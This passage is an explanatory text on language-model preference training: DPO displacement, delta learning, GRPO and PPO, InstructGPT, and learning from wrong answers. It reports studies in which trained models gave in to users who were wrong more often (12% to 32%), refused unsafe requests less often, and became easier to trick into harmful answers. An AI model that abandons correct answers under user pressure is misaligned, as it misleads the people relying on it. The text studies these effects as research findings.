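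The shift in the third row is harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer. The other rows include shifts toward the opposite meaning.

For longer replies, the theory predicts more displacement when the two replies produce similar internal states. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen reply, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by

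$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. They ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the further the chosen replies' log-probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, an earlier explanation, did not predict the falls.

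The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two replies to a set of unsafe requests, and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of requests both replies were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Every pair was meant to encourage refusals, but training against one refusal made others less likely too.

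Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the chosen reply also kept the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less. DPO on a separate set of replies, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

The chosen replies in Razin and colleagues' least similar pairs became more likely under DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts some researchers' argument that DPO must make chosen replies less likely. The argument is strongest when developers first train the model to imitate those replies. If the reference model matches their frequencies perfectly, its imitation loss is at its minimum, and any change must lower their average log-probability. Real models don't reach that minimum. The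 2026 work also describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from almost every reply to the model's most confident one. Reversed imitation had a similar effect in the three-token example.

Later methods try to stop chosen replies from losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen replies that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, a modified loss that pulls a reply's probability back up more strongly the further it has fallen, 4.21% did. *ACPO* (2026) applies separate limits to the chosen and rejected replies in models that handle images and text. Under plain DPO, the chosen replies' implied reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the rejected replies' reward fell to −25. ACPO kept the chosen replies'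 reward from falling without narrowing the gap between the two rewards.

It is less clear whether these changes produce better models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding an imitation term largely kept the chosen replies from becoming less likely, but it cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for the number of tests. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement often does no harm in general instruction-following, because a complaint, for example, has many good answers. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that few replies to mathematics and reasoning problems are correct, and lists several studies in which DPO lowered scores on them.

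### Learning from two weak replies

Because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, the chosen reply might not need to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by removing the strongest replies from a public set of preference pairs, so that every remaining chosen reply came from a model weaker than the two Llama models they were training. They trained one copy of each Llama model to imitate the chosen replies and another with DPO on the full pairs.

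| Model and training | Average of eight tests | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, before | 57.8 | 18.7 |
| Imitating the chosen replies | 54.0 | 12.3 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 8B, before | 63.9 | 24.9 |
| Imitating the chosen replies | 56.1 | 8.9 |
| DPO on the pairs | 64.5 | 26.3 |

Imitating the chosen replies lowered both models' performance toward that of their weaker teachers, while DPO with the same chosen replies improved it slightly. Geng and colleagues call this *delta learning*, in which a model can improve from the difference between two replies even if imitating the better one would make it worse.

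To isolate the difference, they chose a quality that a program can measure, the number of bold section headings in a reply. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per reply.

| Training | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating replies with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitating replies with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating replies with 2 headings | 2.9 |
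| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Pairs of equal replies had almost no effect and reversed pairs had the opposite effect, so the direction of the difference caused the change. DPO can also push a model well past its training examples. No training reply had more than three headings, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model learned from the pairs that more headings are better, and no pair included a reply with too many headings.

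A second controlled test measured general quality. Llama 8B and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. DPO then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers, so no chosen reply could be better than what it already wrote. Its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, and the score on one test fell, but the drop with reversed pairs makes it unlikely that DPO helps regardless of which reply the model is trained to prefer.

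These controls come closer than most earlier comparisons to showing what a bad reply adds. The imitation-trained and DPO-trained models learned from the same chosen replies, so the authorship and quality of those replies can't explain the difference. The two methods still use different losses, since DPO also compares the model with a reference model. The equal and reversed pairs help separate the effect of the loss from that of the bad reply, because they keep the loss the same and change only how the two replies compare.

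Geng and colleagues also prove a simplified version of the hypothesis. In the proof, the student and its two teachers are linear classifiers, each described by a vector $\theta$, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its direction is to that of the correct vector $\theta^*$. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}.$$

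The part of this direction that points toward $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the chosen and rejected teachers make with $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. The rest comes from the teachers' errors, which can harm the student if they resemble its own, but random errors rarely point in similar directions in a space with many dimensions. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

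The student's training must also stop in time, because the errors add up if the student keeps moving in the same direction. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Matching pairs made with stronger models

Geng and colleagues ran a practical test with Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models. Tülu 3's developers had built their preference pairs from the replies of large models and used GPT-4o to score these replies, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter starting model and the prompts, but took every chosen reply from one small model and every rejected reply from a smaller one, without having anyone judge the individual pairs.

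| Pairs used for DPO | Average of 11 tests | Open-ended requests | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 81.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 83.4 | 42.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen replies lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the same pairs, and it chose the larger model's reply 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than training on pairs labeled by the rule that the larger model's reply is better. The method also worked on a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0, against 54.8 with that model's original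 pairs.

The teacher, Qwen 3B, averaged 57.5 over the 11 tests, about the same as the starting model, but it scored 63.1 in competition mathematics, where the starting model scored 31.2. The gain in that subject could therefore reflect ordinary learning from a better source. The gain on open-ended requests is harder to explain this way, because the trained model scored 36.1, well above both Qwen 3B (17.8) and the starting model (12.2). The result with Llama 3B is also harder to explain this way, since that model was slightly worse than the student at school mathematics and still helped it improve by 5.5 points.

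Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the replies on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected replies grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The student model got worse when the chosen replies came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. In both cases, training lowered the probability of the chosen replies as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both replies are much better than the student's own, making them less probable suppresses good behaviour.

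Most of the experiments used DPO. SimPO, a related loss that doesn't use a reference model, also worked, reaching 62.4. No student had more than 8 billion parameters. Most of the tests measured knowledge, reasoning or coding, so they give limited evidence about conversation.

### Unwanted differences between the teachers

A preference pair made from two models' replies reflects every difference between the models, including unwanted ones. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, the model trained to prefer Qwen 3B's replies over Qwen 1.5B's became easier to trick into harmful answers. Its average resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1. Qwen 3B was itself easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1), so training may have passed on that weakness along with the better answers.

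A larger case is OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of the model got worse when it was trained further to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. Pairing the same texts with much poorer ones gave a useful training signal, so the developers made the rejected replies as poor as they could.

The version of OLMo 3 for ordinary instructions was trained on about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 125,000 of them as delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen replies and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked both replies from those written by a pool of 23 models.

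Blank and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave in to a user who was wrong. They asked 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards.

Training on different parts of the data traced the increase mainly to the delta-learning pairs. With only those pairs, the rate was 35%. With only the pairs picked by GPT-4.1, the increase was less than half as large as with the full data. Swapping the better and worse replies in the delta-learning pairs cut the rate to 0.6%, far below its starting level. Of the two teachers, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 further models trained on different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of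 the variation in the students' rates.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains how this can happen. If one model $C$ writes every chosen reply and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is $\log[p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x)]$, which measures how much more typical the reply is of $C$ than of $R$. Substituting it into the tilt gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

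The trained model moves toward whatever the larger teacher does more often than the smaller one. This includes giving in to users, even if none of the pairs show it.

The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of the roughly 260,000. Chosen replies endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that an automatic method ranked most suspicious did not reduce the problem, and 75,000 randomly drawn pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

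Imitating only the chosen replies produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other losses that use both good and bad replies, including KTO, which doesn't need them in pairs, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. So the contrast between good and bad replies, which lets a student surpass weak teachers, also passes on the teachers' differences in character more strongly than imitation does. Blank and colleagues recommend pairing teachers that give in about equally often, for example by having a judge choose from a large pool of models. Their tests covered only short factual answers and students with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

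### How bad the rejected reply should be

Developers still disagree about whether the preferred or the rejected reply in a pair deserves more effort. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, improving the preferred replies helped DPO until they were about as good as those of the model being trained. Further improvements made little difference to DPO, while imitation kept improving with the quality of its examples. Models gained more from DPO with preferred replies from a 3-billion-parameter model than from imitating a 72-billion-parameter one.

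BlenderBot 3x seems to show the reverse, since imitating its good replies alone brought nearly all the improvement in the reward model's rating. The results may differ because rejected replies matter most once a model has little more to learn from imitation. The Tülu and OLMo models had already imitated large sets of strong answers, and *Olmo 3* describes its model as close to the limit of what imitation could teach.

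Researchers also disagree about how poor the worse reply should be. The OLMo 3 developers wanted the worst available, but Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that models learn more from plausible mistakes than from obvious ones. Their evidence comes from mathematics, not dialogue. They trained a model to write wrong solutions that look right, rewarding it for a wrong final answer, a correct format and a high score from a reward model. In one example, the reward model gave the plausible wrong solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

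They then ran DPO on models already trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen replies were each model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the rejected replies varied. The table gives the average over seven tests.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
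| Llama3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible mistakes worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, and training on ordinary mistakes made every model worse. But the gains from plausible mistakes over reinforcement learning alone were tiny, between 0.24 and 0.55 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the improvement came entirely from one set of science questions, where the score rose from 85.67 to 90.44. Averaged over the other six tests, the model trained on plausible mistakes did slightly worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

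In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) tested near misses on puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. They made rejected answers by altering the correct grid or the rule behind it. With the best kind of alteration for each model, adding DPO after imitation raised three models' scores on one set of puzzles from 59.38% to 61.50%, from 71.25% to 72.38% and from 96.25% to 97.00%. On a harder set, three of the four kinds of altered grid lowered one model's score. Yang and colleagues did not compare near misses with obviously wrong answers, so their results support the use of rejected answers more than they support any particular kind.

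Using plausible rejected answers seems to conflict with the finding that similar pairs cause displacement. The explanation may be that two solutions can look alike and still differ in a way that software can check. Di and colleagues used only rejected answers that they knew were wrong. When they dropped that requirement and ran DPO on a model without earlier reinforcement learning, its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 33.28 to 26.99. With the requirement in place, the average rose to 34.53.

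Dialogue rarely offers such a check. A rejected reply that gives the wrong refund date for the shop contains a definite error to avoid, but if both replies give the right date and one is slightly warmer, the label is less reliable and training still makes a good answer less likely. Razin and colleagues' safety experiment used similarly close pairs, some with two refusals and others with two compliant answers. Training on either type alone made the models refuse less often.

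## Scoring the model's own fresh replies during training

DPO usually trains on pairs of replies collected beforehand, often from other models. Reinforcement learning, as most language model developers now use the term, trains on replies the model has just written. A program scores these replies, updates the model and has it write new ones, so the training data include the mistakes the model currently makes.

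### One round of training

Suppose the shop's model drafts four replies to the blender complaint. A rule gives 1 to a reply that grants the refund correctly and 0 to any other, and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, turns each score $r_i$ into an *advantage* by comparing it with the scores of the other replies to the same message:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

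where $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Here $\bar r$ is 0.25 and $s$ is about 0.43, so the good reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The program then changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The good reply gets an imitation step at 1.73 times the usual size, and each of the other replies gets a reversed imitation step at 0.58 times the usual size.

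Those three replies became negative samples because they scored below their group's average, not because anyone labelled them as bad. With a judge that scores from 0 to 1, a reply that gets 0.7 has an advantage of +1.73 if the other three get 0.3, and −1.73 if the other three get 0.9. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A reply that gets 0.70 when the other three get 0.71 has an advantage of −1.73, even if the gap is only noise in the judge's scores.

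Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the direction of training on average, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one and no update can raise them all together. The subtraction mainly makes individual updates less noisy.

Fresh sampling also makes reversed imitation safer. On fixed data, each update pushes "denied" down by 0.99 even when its probability is 0.01. When the model generates its own training data, a token that rare appears in one draw out of 100, so the average push is about 0.01.

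### Clipping and the KL penalty

Writing replies is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the replies come from a slightly older version of the model. PPO allows for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

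where the clip function keeps the ratio within the stated range and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. If "issued" had a probability of 0.5 in a good reply, the loss stops pushing it up once it reaches 0.6. If "denied" had a probability of 0.2 in a bad reply, the loss stops pushing it down at 0.16.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, but the changes can still add up over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty limits this cumulative drift.

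GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO but calculates advantages differently. PPO trains a critic to predict the reward from each point in a reply, so tokens in the same reply can have different advantages. GRPO saves computation by not training a critic, and gives every token in a reply the same advantage. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers have recently favoured methods without a critic.

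### InstructGPT

The best-known comparison of this kind of training with imitation is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Nearly half of the prompts in the ranking data were requests for a piece of writing, and 8.4% were chat.

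In the first stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out answers got worse after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with more passes, so they trained for 16. In the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 preference pairs. The researchers used these pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. In a separate check, reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose rankings they were trained on, about the same rate at which two contractors agreed with each other.

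The third stage used PPO on 31,000 prompts that came without human answers. The model wrote about 256,000 replies, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ kept the model near its imitation-trained starting point.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to those of the imitation-trained model of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the imitation-trained model. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as hedging on easy questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

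Reward training also damaged other skills. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
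| DROP, questions that need counting or comparing (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, picking a sensible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". They reversed most of the losses by also training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, using eight times as many of these examples as scored replies. The final InstructGPT includes this step. In tests on their smallest model, making the KL penalty 100 times stronger instead lowered the reward sharply and still didn't restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP.

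The 73.4% preference measures the benefit of the whole training method. InstructGPT learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the imitation-trained model never used, and its training took about 12 times as much computation. The comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the rankings, from negative samples, or from training on the model's own replies.

Developers have since replaced the three-stage recipe with longer and more varied sequences, such as those of *Muse Glimmer 30B* and *K2-Horizon*. Zhao and colleagues group the stages by purpose. Some enable the model to write replies it would otherwise hardly ever produce, others improve replies it already writes, and later ones preserve earlier gains or transfer them to another model.

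Some methods combine imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which the training program supplies the start of a correct answer and the model writes the rest. The program applies the imitation loss to the part it supplied and the reward to the part the model wrote. Another method switches to imitation whenever the model's success rate drops below a threshold, because rewards give little guidance when almost every attempt fails.

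### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

GRPO makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely in the same update. To learn what each change contributes, researchers have trained models with only one of the two, on math problems where software can check the final answer.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems. They trained one version of the model only on its correct solutions, making those more probable, and another only on its incorrect solutions, making those less probable. The table gives accuracy on one try and the chance that at least one of 256 tries is right, both in per cent.

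| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
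| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one try per problem, the trained models have similar scores. With 256 tries, training on right answers alone left the model worse than before training on all three tests, while training on wrong answers alone preserved or improved its performance. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the gaps on those tests amount to a few problems each.

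The contrast was larger for Qwen3-4B, a model that can either answer directly or write out long reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer directly. Learning only from its wrong answers, it reached 94.0% accuracy on MATH with one attempt per problem, close to the 94.5% it scored with long reasoning. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training only on right answers brought no improvement.

A model can improve from wrong answers alone because the probability taken from each one goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, as in the earlier three-token example. Zhu and colleagues also point out that tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as routine grammar, change little even when they appear in a wrong answer.

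In their formulas, the loss for right answers is minus the probability of answering correctly, and the loss for wrong answers is the probability of answering incorrectly. These two probabilities add up to one, so the losses differ only by a constant. With unlimited samples, both methods would push the model in the same direction.

The shop's model shows why they still produce different results. It gives "issued" a probability of 0.5, "sent" 0.3 and "denied" 0.2, and only "denied" is wrong. The table shows the push on each token's score after a single draw.

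| Token drawn | Chance | Right answers only: issued, sent, denied | Wrong answers only: issued, sent, denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| issued | 50% | +0.50, −0.30, −0.20 | none |
| sent | 30% | −0.50, +0.70, −0.20 | none |
| denied | 20% | none | +0.50, +0.30, −0.80 |
| Average | | +0.10, +0.06, −0.16 | +0.10, +0.06, −0.16 |

The averages match, but when the model trains on right answers only, each draw of "issued" or "sent" makes the other less likely. If "issued" comes up several times in a row, it becomes more likely to come up again, and the model may stop writing "sent" altogether. These swings continue even after "denied" has disappeared, whereas training on wrong answers only stops once the model makes no more mistakes. In the experiments, the spread of the model's probabilities (its *entropy*) dropped quickly with right answers only and stayed near its original level with wrong answers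 only.

These experiments show that penalizing wrong answers disturbs the model less than rewarding right ones. Cheng cites them as support for the broader claim that bad marks carry more information than good ones. They don't establish that, because when the model writes every answer and each one is either right or wrong, marking the wrong ones also identifies the right ones.

When the model trained on wrong answers alone, performance fell noticeably after hundreds of updates. Including right answers at one-tenth weight prevented the decline.

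In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model can get with right answers alone. Their models wrote four solutions per problem. The simplest method, RAFT, discards the wrong solutions and trains the model to imitate the rest before it writes the next batch. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Reinforce uses scores of +1 and −1 without subtracting an average. The table gives accuracy at one try, averaged over three mathematics tests.

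| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Right answers only (RAFT) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Right answers only, with clipping (RAFT++) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Both (Reinforce) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Both (PPO) | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Both (GRPO) | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Both, without all-right or all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones raised the model's score on a single try by less than one point, judging by the gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster for about the first 100 rounds, but then its entropy settled at a low level, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues let the Llama model's token probabilities rise by up to 28% per batch instead of 20%, its answers stayed more varied and it did better late in training.

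Training on wrong answers could also do harm. Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models, by 3.4 points on Llama. Dropping the problems on which all four solutions were wrong brought the largest gain in training reward. On such a problem, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four solutions, which shifts probability to unchecked ones. GRPO avoids this because all the advantages in such a group are zero. However, this explanation doesn't account for why subtracting the average score, which also cancels these groups, did not improve the reward by itself.

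When Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong answers only, they kept the groups in which every answer was wrong, and their model still improved. This is most likely because it was already strong, with 63.2% accuracy on MATH with one attempt per problem. When most of a model's attempts are right, probability taken from a wrong answer mostly goes to right ones. The Llama model started at 13.1% on Xiong and colleagues' tests, so probability taken from one wrong answer could easily go to another.

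Checking only the final answer also penalizes every correct step that came before a mistake. Di and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2026) in which training directly on wrong reasoning improved results outside the training subject. This suggests that wrong solutions contain useful material.

### What may not hold in chat

A wrong answer in mathematics is wrong regardless of the other attempts. In chat, the score usually comes from a reward model or a judge, and training subtracts the batch's average score. Zhu and colleagues note that a reply's reward can then change sign depending on the rest of the batch. A "negatives only" rule for the shop would penalize a good refund message whenever the other drafts were slightly better. The scores can also be wrong in ways that a check of a numerical answer can't be.

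Penalizing a bad reply makes it less likely, but doesn't necessarily make good replies more likely. BlenderBot 3x became incoherent when its developers penalized unsafe replies without giving it enough good alternatives. The models in the mathematics experiments already had a fair chance of finding the right answer, so probability taken from wrong answers could go to right ones.

Getting at least one success in 256 tries also matters less for a chatbot. A mathematics program can check all 256 solutions and keep a correct one, but the shop sends one reply and has no equivalent check. Variety still matters during training, because training can reinforce a better wording only if the model sometimes writes it. The experiments don't show whether a more varied model gives customers better replies. Zhu and colleagues list subjective tasks and graded scores as untested.

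### Why the model's own replies might matter

A model trained by imitation never trains on its own mistakes. When the shop's model writes the training replies, its mistakes appear in the data as often as it makes them. If it tends to write "Your refund was denied" and then invent a reason, the program can lower the probability of that whole reply. It can also raise the probability of a draft in which the model corrects the error.

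The program can only score what the model writes, so a good reply that the model rarely writes is rarely rewarded. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing an excellent reply, that reply appears in about 0.4% of groups of four. Imitation can teach that reply directly from a recorded example.

Fresh sampling may also change the model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared imitation with GRPO that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. It trained dozens of versions with each method, varying the settings, and compared how well they kept older skills at the same accuracy on the new task. The older skills stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but declined with imitation, most sharply when the new task was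 mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose the shop's only rule is never to write "denied". One model that obeys the rule drops "denied" and scales up the probabilities of the other words in proportion, to 0.625 for "issued" and 0.375 for "sent". Another always writes "sent". The logarithm of new probability over old, which the KL penalty uses, averages 0.22 for the first model and 1.20 for the second. Imitating an agent who always wrote "sent" would produce the second model. When the model writes its own drafts, they contain both good wordings in about the proportions it already uses, so training tends to keep it closer to the first model.

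Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small image network trained to recognize digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. The network's KL distance from its original answers on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. The same measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

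Two further tests suggest that fresh sampling reduces forgetting because of the solutions it leads to. In the digit task, the researchers trained the network to imitate the set of correct labels closest to its original answers, and this caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also trained a second model to imitate the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it kept old skills as well as the first did. A developer with suitable data could therefore reduce forgetting through imitation alone.

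Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to negative samples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of fresh or fixed data, with or without negative samples. Both methods that used fresh data, even the one without negative samples, preserved more old skills and stayed closer to the original model. This favours fresh sampling as the explanation. But Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ moved away from the original model faster than GRPO did early in training, although both used fresh replies. RAFT++ was also learning faster then, so the two findings may be compatible.

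InstructGPT is harder to reconcile with the theory. PPO lowered its scores on SQuADv2 and translation far more than imitation had, and a much stronger KL penalty didn't prevent the losses in the smaller model. If distance on the new task determined forgetting in general, that penalty should have helped. But the experiments differ in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time with checkable answers, while InstructGPT was trained to score well under a reward model on a wide range of prompts, and its PPO stage followed imitation training.

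### Imitation as preparation for reinforcement learning

Most systems still imitate before they learn from rewards, so developers need an imitation stage that leaves the model easy to improve. High accuracy after imitation doesn't guarantee this. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 100,000 correct puzzle solutions from a larger model, using several imitation losses, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the loss that gave the highest accuracy after imitation led to the lowest accuracy after reinforcement learning.

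Zhang and colleagues blame the mismatch between the recorded solutions and what the student would write. If a solution opens with a step the student can't follow up, imitation makes that opening more likely and leaves the student stuck after it. Their method, PEAR, gives each token's loss a weight based on how plausible the student finds the rest of the solution:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}.$$

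Here $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the solution, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, limits the influence of long continuations. Suppose two tokens remain after "Refund". $\pi_\beta$ gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma$ at 1, the weight on "Refund" is 0.06 divided by 0.72, or about 0.08, so the student hardly learns from that token. The method also caps the weights, because products over long solutions can become very large or very small.

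In the most favourable cases, the gains after reinforcement learning were large. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of logic puzzles in one try, compared with 13.1% after ordinary imitation. With eight tries per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on AIME 2025 rose from 5% to 35%. The parameters of models prepared with PEAR also changed less during reinforcement learning.

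Applying this to the shop would be harder, because human agents' replies don't come with token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR also works when substitute models replace the original writer, and on instruction-following tasks. Its weights also reduce learning from replies that are improbable under the student model, some of which only imitation could teach. Learning less from them could hurt a weak model, because reinforcement learning needs at least some acceptable attempts, and it failed in Chu and colleagues' runs without imitation first.

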